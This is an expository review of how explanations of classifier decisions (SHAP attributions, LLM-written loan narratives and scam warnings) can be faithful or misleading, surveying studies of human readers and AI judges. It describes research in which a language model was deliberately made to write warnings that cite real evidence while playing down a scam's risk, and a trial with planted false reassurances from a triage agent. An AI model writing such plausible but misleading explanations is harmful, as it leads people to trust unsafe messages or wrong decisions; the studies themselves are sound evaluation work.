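# Whether explanations of a classifier's decision give readers a true picture of its reasoning

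## From a classifier's score to a reader's belief

A classifier is a model that assigns a case to a category, such as "scam" or "not scam" for a text message, or "approve" or "refuse" for a loan application. Most classifiers compute a score, often a probability, which the operator compares with a threshold. The person who receives the decision gets a short text giving reasons, but rarely sees the score and could do little with it. Explainable AI is the research field that tries to produce such reasons. For years it mainly produced numbers for specialists, but researchers now increasingly use language models to write the reasons out for everyone else.

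Explaining a classifier's decision to a reader takes four steps. First, the classifier produces a score. Second, an attribution method gives each feature of the case (a word in the message, a field in the application form) a number for how much it pushed the score up or down. The list of these numbers is the attribution. Third, a template or a language model turns the numbers into text. A template is a fixed sentence with slots for the numbers or feature names, while a narrative is free text in which a language model gives a connected account of the reasons for the decision. Fourth, somebody reads the text and forms a belief about the decision, its reasons and its risk. This belief is the reader's understanding. An error can occur at any step even when the other three work correctly.

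### A refused loan

A hypothetical lender uses a model to estimate the risk that an applicant will default. The estimate averages 0.30 across all applicants. For one applicant, a requested repayment term of 48 months adds 0.20 to that average, a low checking account balance adds 0.10, and the lack of a savings record subtracts 0.05. The total is 0.55. The lender refuses anyone at 0.50 or above, so this applicant gets no loan.

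Real models also contain subtractions that look like mistakes. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, trained a credit model on loan applications from 1970s Germany and found that three entries that sound bad for the applicant lowered the estimated risk: no checking account, no or unknown savings, and a "critical" credit history. One applicant in their data resembles the invented one, with a 48-month loan, a checking balance between 0 and 200 Deutschmarks, and an estimated risk of 70 per cent against a threshold of 25. The researchers gave a language model the applicant's details, the averages among accepted applicants, the risk, the threshold and the three largest attributions with their signs, and asked for at most 250 words. The resulting narrative described the 48 months as far above the usual 18 or so among approved applicants, and listed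 the "critical" credit history as a point in the applicant's favour.

A correct explanation for the invented applicant would be, "We put your risk of default at 55 per cent, above our limit of 50, mainly because 48 months is a long time to repay and partly because your checking balance is low. Having no savings record lowered the figure slightly."

With one sign reversed, the explanation would read: "We put your risk of default at 55 per cent, above our limit of 50, because you asked for 48 months, your checking balance is low and you have no savings record." The facts about the applicant, the score and the outcome are all still correct. The error is in the risk direction, meaning whether the text presents a piece of evidence as raising or lowering the risk. If anything, this version sounds more sensible than the correct one. An applicant who believed it might open a savings account before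 applying again, and so lose the 0.05 that having no savings record had counted in their favour.

A text can also get every sign right and still mislead. Suppose an applicant is told, "Your 48-month term is quite ordinary and added only a little, but your low checking balance took your risk to 55 per cent, above our limit of 50." This would get full marks for sign accuracy, the share of features with the right risk direction, but the applicant would conclude that the checking balance had caused the rejection.

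The last version contains no error: "The 48-month term did more than anything else to bring your risk of default to 55 per cent, above our limit of 50." Many applicants would conclude that the lender would have approved a 36-month loan. They may be right, but the explanation doesn't show this, because the 0.20 compares 48 months with the whole mix of terms that applicants ask for, not with 36 months in particular. The problem here is what readers assume an explanation means.

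All of these sentences treat the 0.55 as accurate. If only four in ten applicants with this score default, the model is poorly calibrated, meaning that its probabilities do not match how often the event happens. Even the correct sentence then gives readers the wrong risk. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, found this problem in a loan system they built from end to end on 32,581 public loan records. Its scores ranked applicants very well, but as probabilities they were off by an average of 0.117, more than twice the 0.05 the researchers had set as acceptable.

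### Faithful and plausible

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguished plausibility from faithfulness, and much later work starts from this distinction. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation seems to a reader, whether or not it is true. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the model's output. Both terms were already in use, but Jacovi and Goldberg complained that researchers kept conflating them.

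They give generated text as an example of an explanation that can be plausible without reflecting the classifier's reasoning. A separate component trained to imitate explanations that people wrote learns to produce plausible ones, but nothing in that training ties its output to the classifier. They worried most about a judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with convincing reasons that have little to do with how the model arrived at it.

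They also argued that nobody can judge faithfulness by reading an explanation. A person who understood the model well enough to tell would not need the explanation, so readers' ratings measure plausibility. Better decisions by users do not prove that an explanation is faithful either. They gave the example of a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would come to trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, although the highlights had no connection with how the model reached its own.

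A text that reports an attribution can be faithful to the model, in the sense just described, and, more narrowly, to the attribution itself. It is faithful to the attribution if it reports the numbers accurately, whether or not they are true of the model. An accurate text about a bad attribution is faithful only in this narrower sense, and comparing the text with the numbers cannot reveal the problem. Van den Bulck and colleagues note that studies of narratives most often make this comparison. It is the practical choice because researchers have access to the numbers but not to the model's reasoning.

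### How SHAP divides up a score

The numbers in the loan example have the form of SHAP values, the most widely used attribution for tables of data. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, took the idea from cooperative game theory, where the Shapley value divides a joint payoff among the players who earned it. Here the features are the players, and the payoff is the gap between this applicant's score and the average one. A feature's SHAP value is its average contribution to the score over all combinations of the other features:

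φᵢ = Σ over S of [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

In this formula, n is the number of features, and the sum runs over every set S that leaves out feature i. The term v(S) is the expected score for someone who shares this applicant's values on the features in S, while the remaining features vary as they do among applicants generally. The right-hand bracket is the change in expected score from adding feature i to S. The left-hand bracket is a weight, equal to the probability that exactly the features in S come before i when all the features are put in random order.

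Suppose the loan model gives these expected scores:

| Features set to the applicant's values | Expected score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.30 |
| Term | 0.45 |
| Balance | 0.35 |
| Savings | 0.25 |
| Term and balance | 0.60 |
| Term and savings | 0.40 |
| Balance and savings | 0.30 |
| All three | 0.55 |

The 48-month term adds 0.15 to the score if it is included first, 0.25 after the balance, 0.15 after the savings record and 0.25 after both. Weighting these amounts by 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3 gives a SHAP value of 0.20. The same calculation gives 0.10 for the balance and −0.05 for the savings record. Together, the long term and low balance add 0.10 more than the sum of their separate effects, and SHAP splits the extra 0.10 evenly between them.

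The contributions always sum to the score once one adds the average, or base value, φ₀:

score = φ₀ + φ₁ + … + φₙ, here 0.55 = 0.30 + 0.20 + 0.10 − 0.05

Lundberg and Lee call this local accuracy. They showed that only Shapley values satisfy it along with two other conditions. The first is that a missing feature must get zero. The second is that a feature's share must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other features are. Shapley values take a lot of computation because the number of feature combinations grows quickly, from eight with three features to 131,072 with 17, so software often estimates the values from a sample.

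Removing one feature at a time and noting the drop in the score would take less computation. The drops in the table are 0.25 for the term, 0.15 for the balance and −0.05 for the savings record. They add up to 0.35, more than the 0.25 to be shared out, because the joint effect of term and balance is counted twice. When the evidence is redundant, the drops add up to too little instead. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) includes an example in which a classifier scored a description of an acute stroke. The score was so saturated that deleting any single word lowered it by less than 0.01, and filler words rose in the ranking. Shapley-based methods, which also delete words in groups, ranked the three main stroke cues first.

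### Why an attribution is only a proxy

Numbers that add up exactly to the score can still give a poor idea of the model. As Jacovi and Goldberg pointed out, an explanation is an approximation and by definition loses information. For example, the 0.20 beside the loan term doesn't show that the term adds 0.15 on its own and 0.25 when combined with a low balance.

Attribution methods also give different results for the same model. Pratama and Tseng compared SHAP with LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the classifier's scores on altered copies of the case. The two methods shared eight of their top ten features, but their rankings differed, and the feature that LIME ranked first came eleventh under SHAP. Pratama and Tseng describe an attribution as "evidence about a model, not a transcript of it".

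They also found that an applicant's earlier default ranked only sixteenth of 17 inputs in the attributions. It ranked so low because another input, the lender's internal grade, already reflects past defaults. A text written from these attributions would leave out the earlier default and could be "accurate about the model and still misleading about the decision".

A more direct test is to change a feature and see whether the output changes as the attribution predicts. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) reports such a test on 116 features inside a language model. The sizes of the SHAP values correlated moderately with the sizes of the effects (0.26 for a linear classifier and 0.28 for a small neural network), but the signs of the values had no reliable relation to the direction of the effects. This is a concern for explanations such as "this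 raised your risk", which state a direction. However, a language model's internal features are very different from the fields of a loan form, so the result may not carry over.

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that accepted tests of whether an attribution is faithful can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. A sufficiency test keeps only the features the explanation names and sets the rest to a neutral baseline; the explanation does well if the classifier's score stays high. A comprehensiveness test removes the named features, and the explanation does well if the score falls sharply.

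Their worked case has four features and, after rescaling, a score of 1.00. Three candidate explanations each name two features:

| Features named | Score with only these kept | Score with these removed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.05 | 0.30 |

Features 2 and 3 do better than features 3 and 4 on sufficiency, 0.35 to 0.30. The order flips on comprehensiveness, because removing features 3 and 4 leaves only 0.05 of the score, while removing features 2 and 3 leaves 0.25. Both calculations are correct. Features 1 and 2 do worst on both tests, but the attribution that ranks them highest does best on a third accepted test, infidelity, which here measures how well the attribution's numbers predict the drop in score when one feature is removed. Removing feature 1 alone lowers the score by 0.60, and removing any other single feature lowers it by at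 most 0.15.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that an explanation of this kind leaves its claim ambiguous. "These features mattered" can mean that the score would drop sharply without them or that they would have been enough by themselves to produce it. Which reading is right depends on what the explanation is for, so calling an explanation "faithful" tells readers little unless the test is named.

The choice can harm an applicant. Shanklin and colleagues imagine a case in which a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 points to a risk score, but neither adds any alone. Missed payments independently add 3 points, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. A Shapley method assigns 2 points to each half of the combination, so an explanation limited to two reasons lists the missed payments and the inquiries. Yet correcting either half of the combination would have lowered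 the score by 4 points, more than correcting either listed reason. If the figure for credit use was a clerical error, the applicant would have no prompt to check it.

### From the numbers to the reader

Turning an attribution into text means leaving things out, and language models have learned to do this in human ways. People seldom list all the causes of an event, but choose one or two that seem relevant, recent or surprising. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2024), in *Properties and Challenges of LLM-Generated Explanations*, looked for such habits in 200 GPT-4 answers to general instructions. At least two of the three raters found an explanation in 137 of the answers and, in 79 of those, a list of contributing factors, which is how the study detected selectivity. The paper also uses an older distinction between descriptive explanations, which aim for maximum fidelity to the model, and persuasive ones,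 which suit human preferences in order to build trust, and free text tends towards the persuasive kind.

Pratama and Tseng show how badly the selection can go. Their applicant earned $92,000 a year and asked for a loan of the same amount, and the classifier put the risk at 94 per cent. The loan amount had by far the largest attribution, +0.33. A small language model received the four largest drivers and wrote a fluent paragraph that never mentioned the loan amount. It cited age, income and the purpose of the loan as reasons for the high risk, although all three had negative attributions. One audited case cannot establish how often this happens, but it shows that restricting the input to computed drivers, as this system did, does not guarantee an accurate explanation.

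Asking readers is a poor way to find out whether an explanation has given them a true picture of a classifier's reasoning, for the reason Jacovi and Goldberg gave. A better way is to have them predict the classifier's output. Simulatability is how much an explanation improves someone's ability to make that prediction, on the same case or a related one. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) describes two forms of the test. In forward simulation, the reader sees the input and the explanation and predicts the output. In counterfactual simulation, the reader also sees the original output and predicts the output for an altered input.

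In the loan example, the counterfactual form can catch a reader who was misled by the sentence with the reversed sign. Suppose the reader is asked about another applicant with no savings record, whose risk score of 0.48 is just low enough for approval, and must predict what would happen if the savings entry no longer affected the score. A reader who relied on that sentence would expect the risk to fall. But the entry had been lowering the score, so without its effect the score would rise to 0.53 and the lender would refuse the loan.

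Simulatability overlaps with faithfulness, and *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) even presents it as a special case of faithfulness in which the predictor must be a human or a language-model judge. But an explanation can be perfectly faithful and still be too complicated for anyone to use to predict the classifier's decisions. Language-model judges add another problem, because they can make predictions without using the explanation they are meant to test.

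In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) ran both forms of the test with people on five explanation methods. They found clear gains only for LIME on tabular data and for a prototype-based method in the counterfactual test. Users' ratings of the explanations did not predict which ones helped.

Some researchers also measure utility. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) defines it as whether an explanation helps users achieve their goals, for instance by letting them decide when to rely on a model. The failure to watch for is over-reliance, or accepting a system's output when it is wrong.

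Readers' prior knowledge affects how they judge an explanation. Han, Ektefaie and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, showed 22 computer science students and 22 doctors a series of explanations of image classifiers. Each came with a highlighted region and a faithfulness score, and participants had to recommend or reject the model. With chest X-rays, the doctors' trust depended on whether the highlighted region fitted what they knew about the disease, rather than on the faithfulness score. Students taught to tell male from female monarch butterflies did the same with butterfly images, so the cause seems to be knowledge of the subject rather than being a doctor. Participants without that knowledge relied on the faithfulness score, although not all of those results were statistically significant.

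The groups were small, the models and highlights were invented, and the study measured trust rather than understanding. Still, it suggests that in the case of the refused loan, an experienced loan officer who has long counted missing savings against applicants might find the sentence with the reversed sign more believable than the correct one.

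## Scam warnings that cite the evidence and play down the danger

The loan explanation with the reversed sign cited a real fact about the applicant but got wrong whether it raised or lowered the risk. A scam warning can fail in the same way, and a reader who feels reassured may hand over a password or send money. For *VEXA*, a Virginia Tech paper later retitled *Grounded but Misleading*, An, Ng and colleagues (2026) deliberately had a language model write warnings that cited the words that had led a detector to flag a message, but treated those words as harmless. They wanted to know whether people and AI judges would still see these warnings as well founded, an effect they call the "grounding illusion".

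### From the flagged message to the warning

An and colleagues assembled 105,000 emails, text messages and social media posts from ten public datasets, half of them scams and half ordinary messages. (Many of the datasets label spam, which is a wider category than fraud.) They trained six candidate detectors and kept the best, a small language model called DeBERTa-v3-base. It reached a macro F1 of 0.94 on the test messages. F1 combines precision and recall, and macro F1 is its average over the two classes. They then froze the detector so that its scores and attributions would stay the same throughout the study. They also dropped every message it had misclassified, so all the warnings concerned real scams that it had correctly flagged.

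The researchers used GradientSHAP for the attribution. It estimates SHAP values for a neural network from its gradients, which measure how the score responds to tiny changes in the input. GradientSHAP scores fragments of words, so the researchers added up the fragments' values to get one for each whole word. They removed common words such as "the" but kept web addresses, sums of money and emphatic punctuation. They used the ten words with the largest values as the evidence.

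"Largest" here means largest in absolute size, so the list can include words that lowered the scam score as well as words that raised it. The list omits the signs, so the language model that writes the warning has to infer whether each word raised or lowered the score. The two models may also receive different text. The detector reads at most 512 tokens and loses the beginning of anything longer, while the writing model gets the full message where possible. A warning about a long email could therefore quote an opening line that the detector never read.

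GPT-5.2 wrote the warnings under four conditions. It received only the message in one, the message and the evidence words in another, and both plus an instruction to sound either supportive or analytical in the other two. In each condition, some warnings described the message as risky, in line with the detector, and others played down the risk. The researchers checked by hand that the warnings that played down the risk still referred to the evidence.

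They name four ways the model could weaken a cue: giving it an innocent meaning, adding uncertainty about whether it meant anything, presenting it as normal, or moving it into a different context where it looked less alarming. One of their examples is a message telling the recipient that a bank account "has been suspended" and that they must update their information immediately to avoid a lock. The detector's evidence was "[BANK] account", "suspended", "update" and "account locked".

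The warning that agreed with the detector called the message risky because of its "account-suspension urgency and immediate verification requests", and described these as common phishing tactics for obtaining financial credentials. The weakened version said the message "may reflect a routine banking security procedure" and that requests of this kind "are commonly used in fraud-prevention workflows". The word "may" adds uncertainty, "routine" makes the request seem normal, and the mention of fraud prevention gives it an innocent purpose. The weakened version does not misquote the message, and banks do sometimes suspend accounts.

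### Citing evidence and keeping its direction

The first version of the paper contains a measure that this example defeats. It defined faithfulness as the share of the evidence words that reappear in the explanation, after reducing words to their dictionary forms:

faithfulness = evidence words found in the explanation / all evidence words

If the hyphenated words are split, the aligned bank warning repeats only "account" from the list, because "suspension" is a different dictionary word from "suspended". The weakened warning repeats both "account" and "update", so it is more faithful by this measure.

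A second measure, correctness, used another language model to test whether each explanation supported a fixed statement that it "identifies cues that support assessing message risk". An explanation can identify such cues and still assess the risk as negligible. The measure also gave half credit to explanations that neither supported nor contradicted the statement.

Both measures are useful for checking whether a warning is about the message in question rather than scams in general. However, they only count words, so they can't check whether the warning correctly conveys if the evidence it cites raises or lowers the risk. An explanation has to pass both tests. Sign errors in loan narratives are easier to catch because the attribution there has a plus or minus to compare with the text.

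### Ratings from 28 readers

An and colleagues recruited adults through university mailing lists and online channels, and 28 of them completed the study. Each saw nine scam messages with one explanation apiece, which makes 252 sets of ratings, and the full pool held 18 messages. Participants didn't see the evidence words or learn which kind of explanation they were reading. They rated each explanation from 1 to 5 on five scales:

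- helpfulness, or how far it helps the user understand why the message is risky;
- clarity;
- perceived evidence grounding, or how far it refers to specific cues in the message rather than generic reasoning;
- appropriateness to the message and its context;
- reasoning support, or how far it connects the cues to the detector's risk assessment.

Two AI judges, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, rated explanations of the same messages on the same scales. To summarise the results, the researchers defined a gap score:

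gap = perceived grounding − (helpfulness + appropriateness + reasoning support) / 3

For people who read weakened warnings that cited the detector's evidence, the gap is 3.66 − (3.00 + 3.22 + 3.14) / 3 = 3.66 − 3.12 = 0.54. The paper reports the gap only for this type of warning, but the other gaps in the table can be calculated from its ratings.

| Rater | Warning | Helpfulness | Appropriateness | Reasoning support | Perceived grounding | Gap |
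|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Aligned, with evidence words | 4.27 | 4.14 | 3.92 | 3.89 | −0.22 |
| People | Weakened, with evidence words | 3.00 | 3.22 | 3.14 | 3.66 | 0.54 |
| People | Weakened, without them | 2.68 | 3.16 | 3.08 | 3.03 | 0.06 |
| GPT-5.4 | Aligned, with evidence words | 4.89 | 5.00 | 4.89 | 5.00 | 0.07 |
| GPT-5.4 | Weakened, with evidence words | 1.00 | 1.22 | 2.33 | 3.44 | 1.92 |
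| GPT-5.4 | Weakened, without them | 3.89 | 4.11 | 4.44 | 4.89 | 0.74 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Aligned, with evidence words | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Weakened, with evidence words | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 4.50 | 3.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Weakened, without them | 4.22 | 3.78 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 0.67 |

An and colleagues read the positive gaps as a sign that weakened warnings still look trustworthy when their interpretation is wrong. In their view, people are partly susceptible to this, and AI judges are more so.

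### Whether the gap shows an illusion

This reading is hard to defend because the grounding question is whether the explanation refers to specific cues in the message. The weakened bank warning does, since it mentions the suspension and the request to update the account. A high score is therefore correct, and a reader can give it while recognizing that the explanation is bad advice.

Gemini 2.5 Pro's score of 3.00 could be a sign of discernment, because the score is highest for a reader whom the text hasn't fooled at all. A reader who sees through the weakened warning completely would give it 5 for grounding and 1 for everything else, which is the largest possible gap, 4, while one who believes every word would give it 5 throughout, for a gap of 0.

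The human ratings fit this alternative fairly well. The gap in people's scores was 0.76 larger for the weakened warnings than for the aligned ones. Their grounding score fell by 0.23, while the average of their other three scores fell by 0.99. So the gap grew because people had noticed that something was wrong with the warnings.

The paper argues that helpfulness and appropriateness fell significantly while grounding did not. When the researchers compared each participant's average ratings for the two kinds of warning, helpfulness fell by 1.41 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.72 to 2.10. Grounding fell by 0.39, but its interval ran from a fall of 0.94 to a rise of 0.16, which is compatible with either no change or a fall of nearly a whole point on a five-point scale. The comparison could only use people who had rated both kinds of warning. The published effect sizes imply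 that there were about 22 of them, so the lack of a significant fall in grounding is only weak evidence that it did not fall.

A separate comparison does hold up. Within the weakened warnings, people rated grounding 0.50 points higher than reasoning support (interval 0.29 to 0.71), so they evidently told the two qualities apart.

Some of the difference between aligned and weakened warnings may also come from the messages themselves. An and colleagues state that nine messages got aligned explanations and the other nine got weakened ones. If the second nine contained vaguer scams, their explanations might have received worse ratings regardless of the wording. The paper also illustrates a rotation in which each message appears in every condition, with a different group of participants seeing it each time. That design would remove the problem, but it doesn't match the nine-and-nine split.

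The bigger limitation, to my mind the decisive one for any claim about scam victims, would be hard to fix with more participants.

 

Nobody asked the participants whether the message was safe or what they would do about it. The helpfulness question also revealed the answer by asking how well the text explained "why the message is risky". Someone who receives a message about a suspended account wouldn't have that hint.

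Readers still rated the weakened warnings as less helpful, by a margin too large to put down to chance, and the presence of the detector's words in a warning did not reveal the fault. On the helpfulness scale, a 1 covers explanations that fail to explain the risk or are misleading, which describes the weakened warnings exactly. Yet readers gave them an average of 3.00, "moderately helpful", with a wide spread. Some volunteers may have avoided the bottom of the scale out of politeness, but others may have found the reassurance useful.

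### AI judges as raters

Researchers use language models to rate explanations because the models are cheap and can process thousands of texts. An and colleagues conclude that such judges "may over-trust evidence-grounded explanations". But in their own results, GPT-5.4 gave the lowest possible helpfulness score to all nine weakened warnings that contained evidence words, which suggests the opposite for the warnings that matter most.

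The judges also gave the aligned warnings close to 5 on every scale, so their ratings could hardly separate a good explanation from a slightly better one. More surprisingly, they gave high helpfulness scores to the weakened warnings written without the evidence words (3.89 from GPT-5.4 and 4.22 from Gemini 2.5 Pro), while people found these the least helpful of all. If GPT-5.2 had left most of the risk in because it had no list of cues to work on, people should have rated these texts higher too. An and colleagues attribute the high grounding scores to fluent references to the message but do not explain the helpfulness scores.

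Averages over so few texts can also mislead. If the ratings were whole numbers, Gemini's mean of 1.50 for helpfulness and its reported spread are possible only if seven texts got a 1 and one got a 5. The ninth rating seems to be missing. Gemini apparently rated one warning as an excellent account of the risk, although the researchers had classed it as weakened.

*Beyond Risk Cues* (2026), a benchmark for detecting scam videos, tests more directly whether misleading arguments built on genuine evidence from a video change a model's verdict. A version of the model Qwen3-VL given extra training as a scam classifier detected scams more accurately than the original, but the arguments misled it more often. Providing the arguments for both sides helped Qwen3-VL-235B substantially, but the effect varied from model to model.

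Automatic checkers are an alternative to judges. *CyberCane* (2026), a phishing detection system, includes a checker that compares an explanation's claims with the evidence behind them. It rejected all 30 plausible but wrong explanations in a test set and accepted all nine faithful ones. An older checker that looked only for keywords had accepted all five explanations that invented a figure for the email's similarity to known cases. The errors in the test set included made-up figures, quotations absent from the email and types of attack that the system had not identified. The weakened bank warning contains none of these errors, so a checker would also need to test whether the evidence suggests a scam or a safe message.

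Human checks of explanations can also be unreliable. In an audit of 260 sentences from *CyberCane*'s explanations, the annotator marked 28.8 per cent as contradicted by the evidence, but a later check found that the audit's rates largely reflected the annotator's own mistakes.

### What people believe and do after a warning

Explanations easily get good ratings. Ten people who used explanations from *PiMRef* (2025), another phishing detector, to judge emails gave the explanations an average of 4.7 out of 5 for helpfulness. But whether a warning protects people depends on what they do, and a few experiments have measured that.

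In *Can Large Language Models Automate Phishing Warning Explanations?*, Cau, Desolda and colleagues (2025) counted clicks by participants who had been told they were testing a new email program. The participants read the inbox of a fictional employee called Alice, in which two of the 14 emails were phishing. Anyone who clicked on a phishing link got a warning with an explanation, and could go back or carry on to the site. The study covered 750 people in five groups of 150. One group came from an earlier experiment and had read explanations written by experts.

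The click-through rate on phishing warnings was 7.48 per cent among people who read explanations of suspicious features written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 14.62 per cent among those who read Llama 3.3 70B's. The difference was not statistically significant, and elsewhere the paper gives slightly different figures for the same comparison, 8.90 and 14.29 per cent. Participants rated Llama's warnings as easier to understand than the experts' but clicked no less often, so ratings alone would have suggested that Llama's warnings were better.

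Cau and colleagues also found no significant difference between Claude's warnings and the experts', and concluded that replacing the experts "does not degrade user protection". This is the same weak inference as before, because a test can fail to detect a difference that exists. The earlier experiment produced a better-supported result, that adding expert explanations to generic warnings cut clicks from 20.8 to 11.8 per cent.

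The click study can't show how a weakened explanation would affect readers, because the researchers removed faulty texts beforehand. In one removed text, about a link to a fake Amazon address ending in ".com.cz", Llama 3.1 8B wrote that the ".com" name "is typically found in other types of companies". The text identified the suspicious part of the address but gave a nonsensical reason for suspecting it. Two larger models never produced an explanation for a genuine email that the platform had flagged by mistake. That failure may be useful. *APOLLO* (2024), an early study of phishing warnings written by GPT models, suggests that a strained explanation of a false alarm could alert the reader to the mistake.

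In *SCRIPTMIND*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) had 98 participants listen to a simulated call from a fake prosecutor and rate their suspicion at five stages. Participants knew that the caller might be real or a fraud. One group had no help, another got a single alert when the caller asked for financial information, and a third got AI predictions of the caller's next statements throughout the call. When the caller asked for financial information, average suspicion was 5.23 with no help, 6.00 with the single alert and 6.27 with the predictions. At the final stage, it was 4.43, 5.63 and 5.73, respectively.

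The groups differed significantly at both stages, but most of the difference was between getting a warning and getting none. The running AI text added only 0.27 and 0.10 points to the effect of a single alert. Since every participant heard a scam, the experiment also can't show whether the text improved their judgement or just made them warier of callers in general.

In *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory*, Adnan, Manjunath and Khare (2026) studied scams that develop over long conversations and recorded what 45 people chose to do after reading AI-written advice. Participants chose a safe action after 86.7 per cent of 270 scam warnings, and after two-thirds of the warnings they disagreed with. But there was no control group, and in a separate survey 83 per cent of 100 people without the system also picked the safer response to a suspicious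 situation. The two questions differed, so the comparison is rough, but it gives little reason to credit the advice for the safe choices. Adnan and colleagues say they have not tested whether the advice reflects the cues their detector used.

None of these three experiments gave people a text that argued against a correct warning. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) is not about scams, but it comes closer to the question An and colleagues left out. Participants judged whether an AI's answer was correct and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. Explanations led them to accept more answers, including wrong ones.

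In the closest test with phishing emails, *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025), 167 professional security analysts sorted real emails, some of them with help from a Microsoft AI agent that gave a verdict and a short justification. The agent had made no mistakes on these emails, so Bono, who works at Microsoft, planted some. For a phishing email that imitated Microsoft 365, he changed the verdict to "not malicious" and attached the justification the agent had written for a genuine Microsoft 365 email. He made sure that no detail in the borrowed text obviously clashed with the phishing email.

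Analysts who saw the false reassurance missed the phishing email 46 per cent of the time, against 17 per cent for analysts working without the agent. False alarms had much less effect. When the agent wrongly labelled a harmless email malicious, 54 per cent of analysts made the same mistake, compared with 48 per cent of those without it, and the difference was not significant.

Bono takes the result as a reason to stop showing analysts the emails that the agent has cleared, since analysts tend to agree with the agent. This saves a lot of time, but nobody would then catch the phishing emails that the agent misses. Analysts working alone caught 83 per cent of the planted phishing emails.

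The trial does not show how much of the harm came from the justification, because Bono changed the verdict and the justification together. Bono had also told the analysts that "not malicious" verdicts were right 95 per cent of the time, which gave them a good reason to trust one. The verdict appeared on the main screen, but the justification was in a separate file among the email's other materials, and some of the analysts who missed the phishing email may never have opened that file.

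## Loan, job and school refusals retold by language models

A language model that explains a refusal usually receives a SHAP table for the applicant, with a plus or minus sign beside each feature, and only has to put the table into words. The model in the scam study had no such signs. Even with them, GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, gets the direction of a feature's effect wrong more than a quarter of the time, and most of these mistakes make the refusal sound better justified than it was.

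### From SHAP tables to stories

In *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models*, Martens, Hinns and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 a person's details and SHAP values and asked for a "plausible, fluent story" about the prediction. The story could be up to eight sentences long and had to focus on the features with the largest values and end with a summary, partly because summaries make a text more persuasive. They called the results SHAPstories.

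Lay participants found the stories convincing in 93.2 per cent of cases, and data scientists in 77.8 per cent. However, only the data scientists saw the SHAP values, so lay readers could not notice a wrong sign. Five data scientists complained that the stories made assumptions that might be false, and one called this "postulating beyond the facts". Of the 36 data scientists, 91.7 per cent thought the stories would make a general audience more confident in its understanding, but only 38.9 per cent felt more confident themselves.

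Readers can find errors in one of the published examples without a SHAP table. The applicant rented, but the story said they lived in "their own house". It also said that they "recently took a loan amounting to 750 DM", which seems to be the loan the classifier had just refused them.

A further 68 people answered questions about credit decisions, some from stories and some from SHAP plots. With a story, 83.8 per cent picked the right one-sentence summary of the reasons, against 33.8 per cent with a plot. More people also correctly judged how a change in two features would affect the decision when they had a story (64.7 per cent) than when they had a plot (48.5 per cent). These are large differences, but each question was about a different applicant, and some applicants may have been easier to understand. The results also don't show whether a story would do better than a plain template.

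In *Explingo*, Zytek, Pido and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o write narratives and then grade them under a separate prompt. Its accuracy grades matched human labels on 48 of 50 test narratives. The researchers had earlier proposed a middle grade for narratives that were "accurate but misleading", but they dropped it because neither people nor models could apply it consistently.

Martens's group in Antwerp now distinguishes a description, which lists the features and their contributions, from a narrative, which connects them. Cedro and Martens (2026), in *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations*, give the example of a credit applicant whose requested amount added 0.13 to the risk and whose age, 22, subtracted 0.12. In the narrative, the classifier "starts by looking at" the amount, and the applicant's age then "pulls the assessment back". The SHAP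 table contains no such sequence, because a SHAP value averages over every order in which the features could be added.

Cedro and Martens regard this kind of continuity as a virtue. For one of their measures, they shuffle a text's sentences and record how much harder the text becomes for a language model to predict. They treat a larger increase as a sign of a more narrative text. A writer could therefore score well by inventing a sequence that the attribution lacks.

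### Value, sign and rank

Most of these studies check narratives with a method from Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024), in *How good is my story?*. A second language model, the extractor, reads the narrative and notes three things about each feature: the value the text gives for it, whether the text presents it as raising or lowering the score, and its rank in importance. A program then compares these notes with the SHAP table and calculates value, sign and rank accuracy, each with the same formula:

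accuracy = correct entries / (features scored − features for which the text gives no entry)

The refused loan from the start (term +0.20, checking balance +0.10, no savings record −0.05) shows what the formula catches.

| Explanation | Value | Sign | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2/2 | 3/3 | 3/3 |
| Savings record presented as raising the risk | 2/2 | 2/3 | 3/3 |
| Savings record left out | 1/1 | 2/2 | 2/2 |
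| Savings left out, balance presented as more important than term | 1/1 | 2/2 | 0/2 |

The checking balance never counts towards value accuracy because "low" is not a figure the extractor can compare. Leaving out the savings record raises sign accuracy from 67 to 100 per cent, so a study also has to count how many of the main features a text mentions. A text that swaps two features loses two marks for rank. None of the scores measures size, so a text could describe the 0.20 as "slight" without losing a mark, provided it put the term first.

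The extractor is fairly reliable. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues wrote 60 narratives by hand and had GPT-4o write another 60 from scrambled SHAP tables. The extractor flagged all 60 of GPT-4o's narratives and eight of the handwritten ones. In seven of those eight, the researchers found that they had made a mistake or written something ambiguous.

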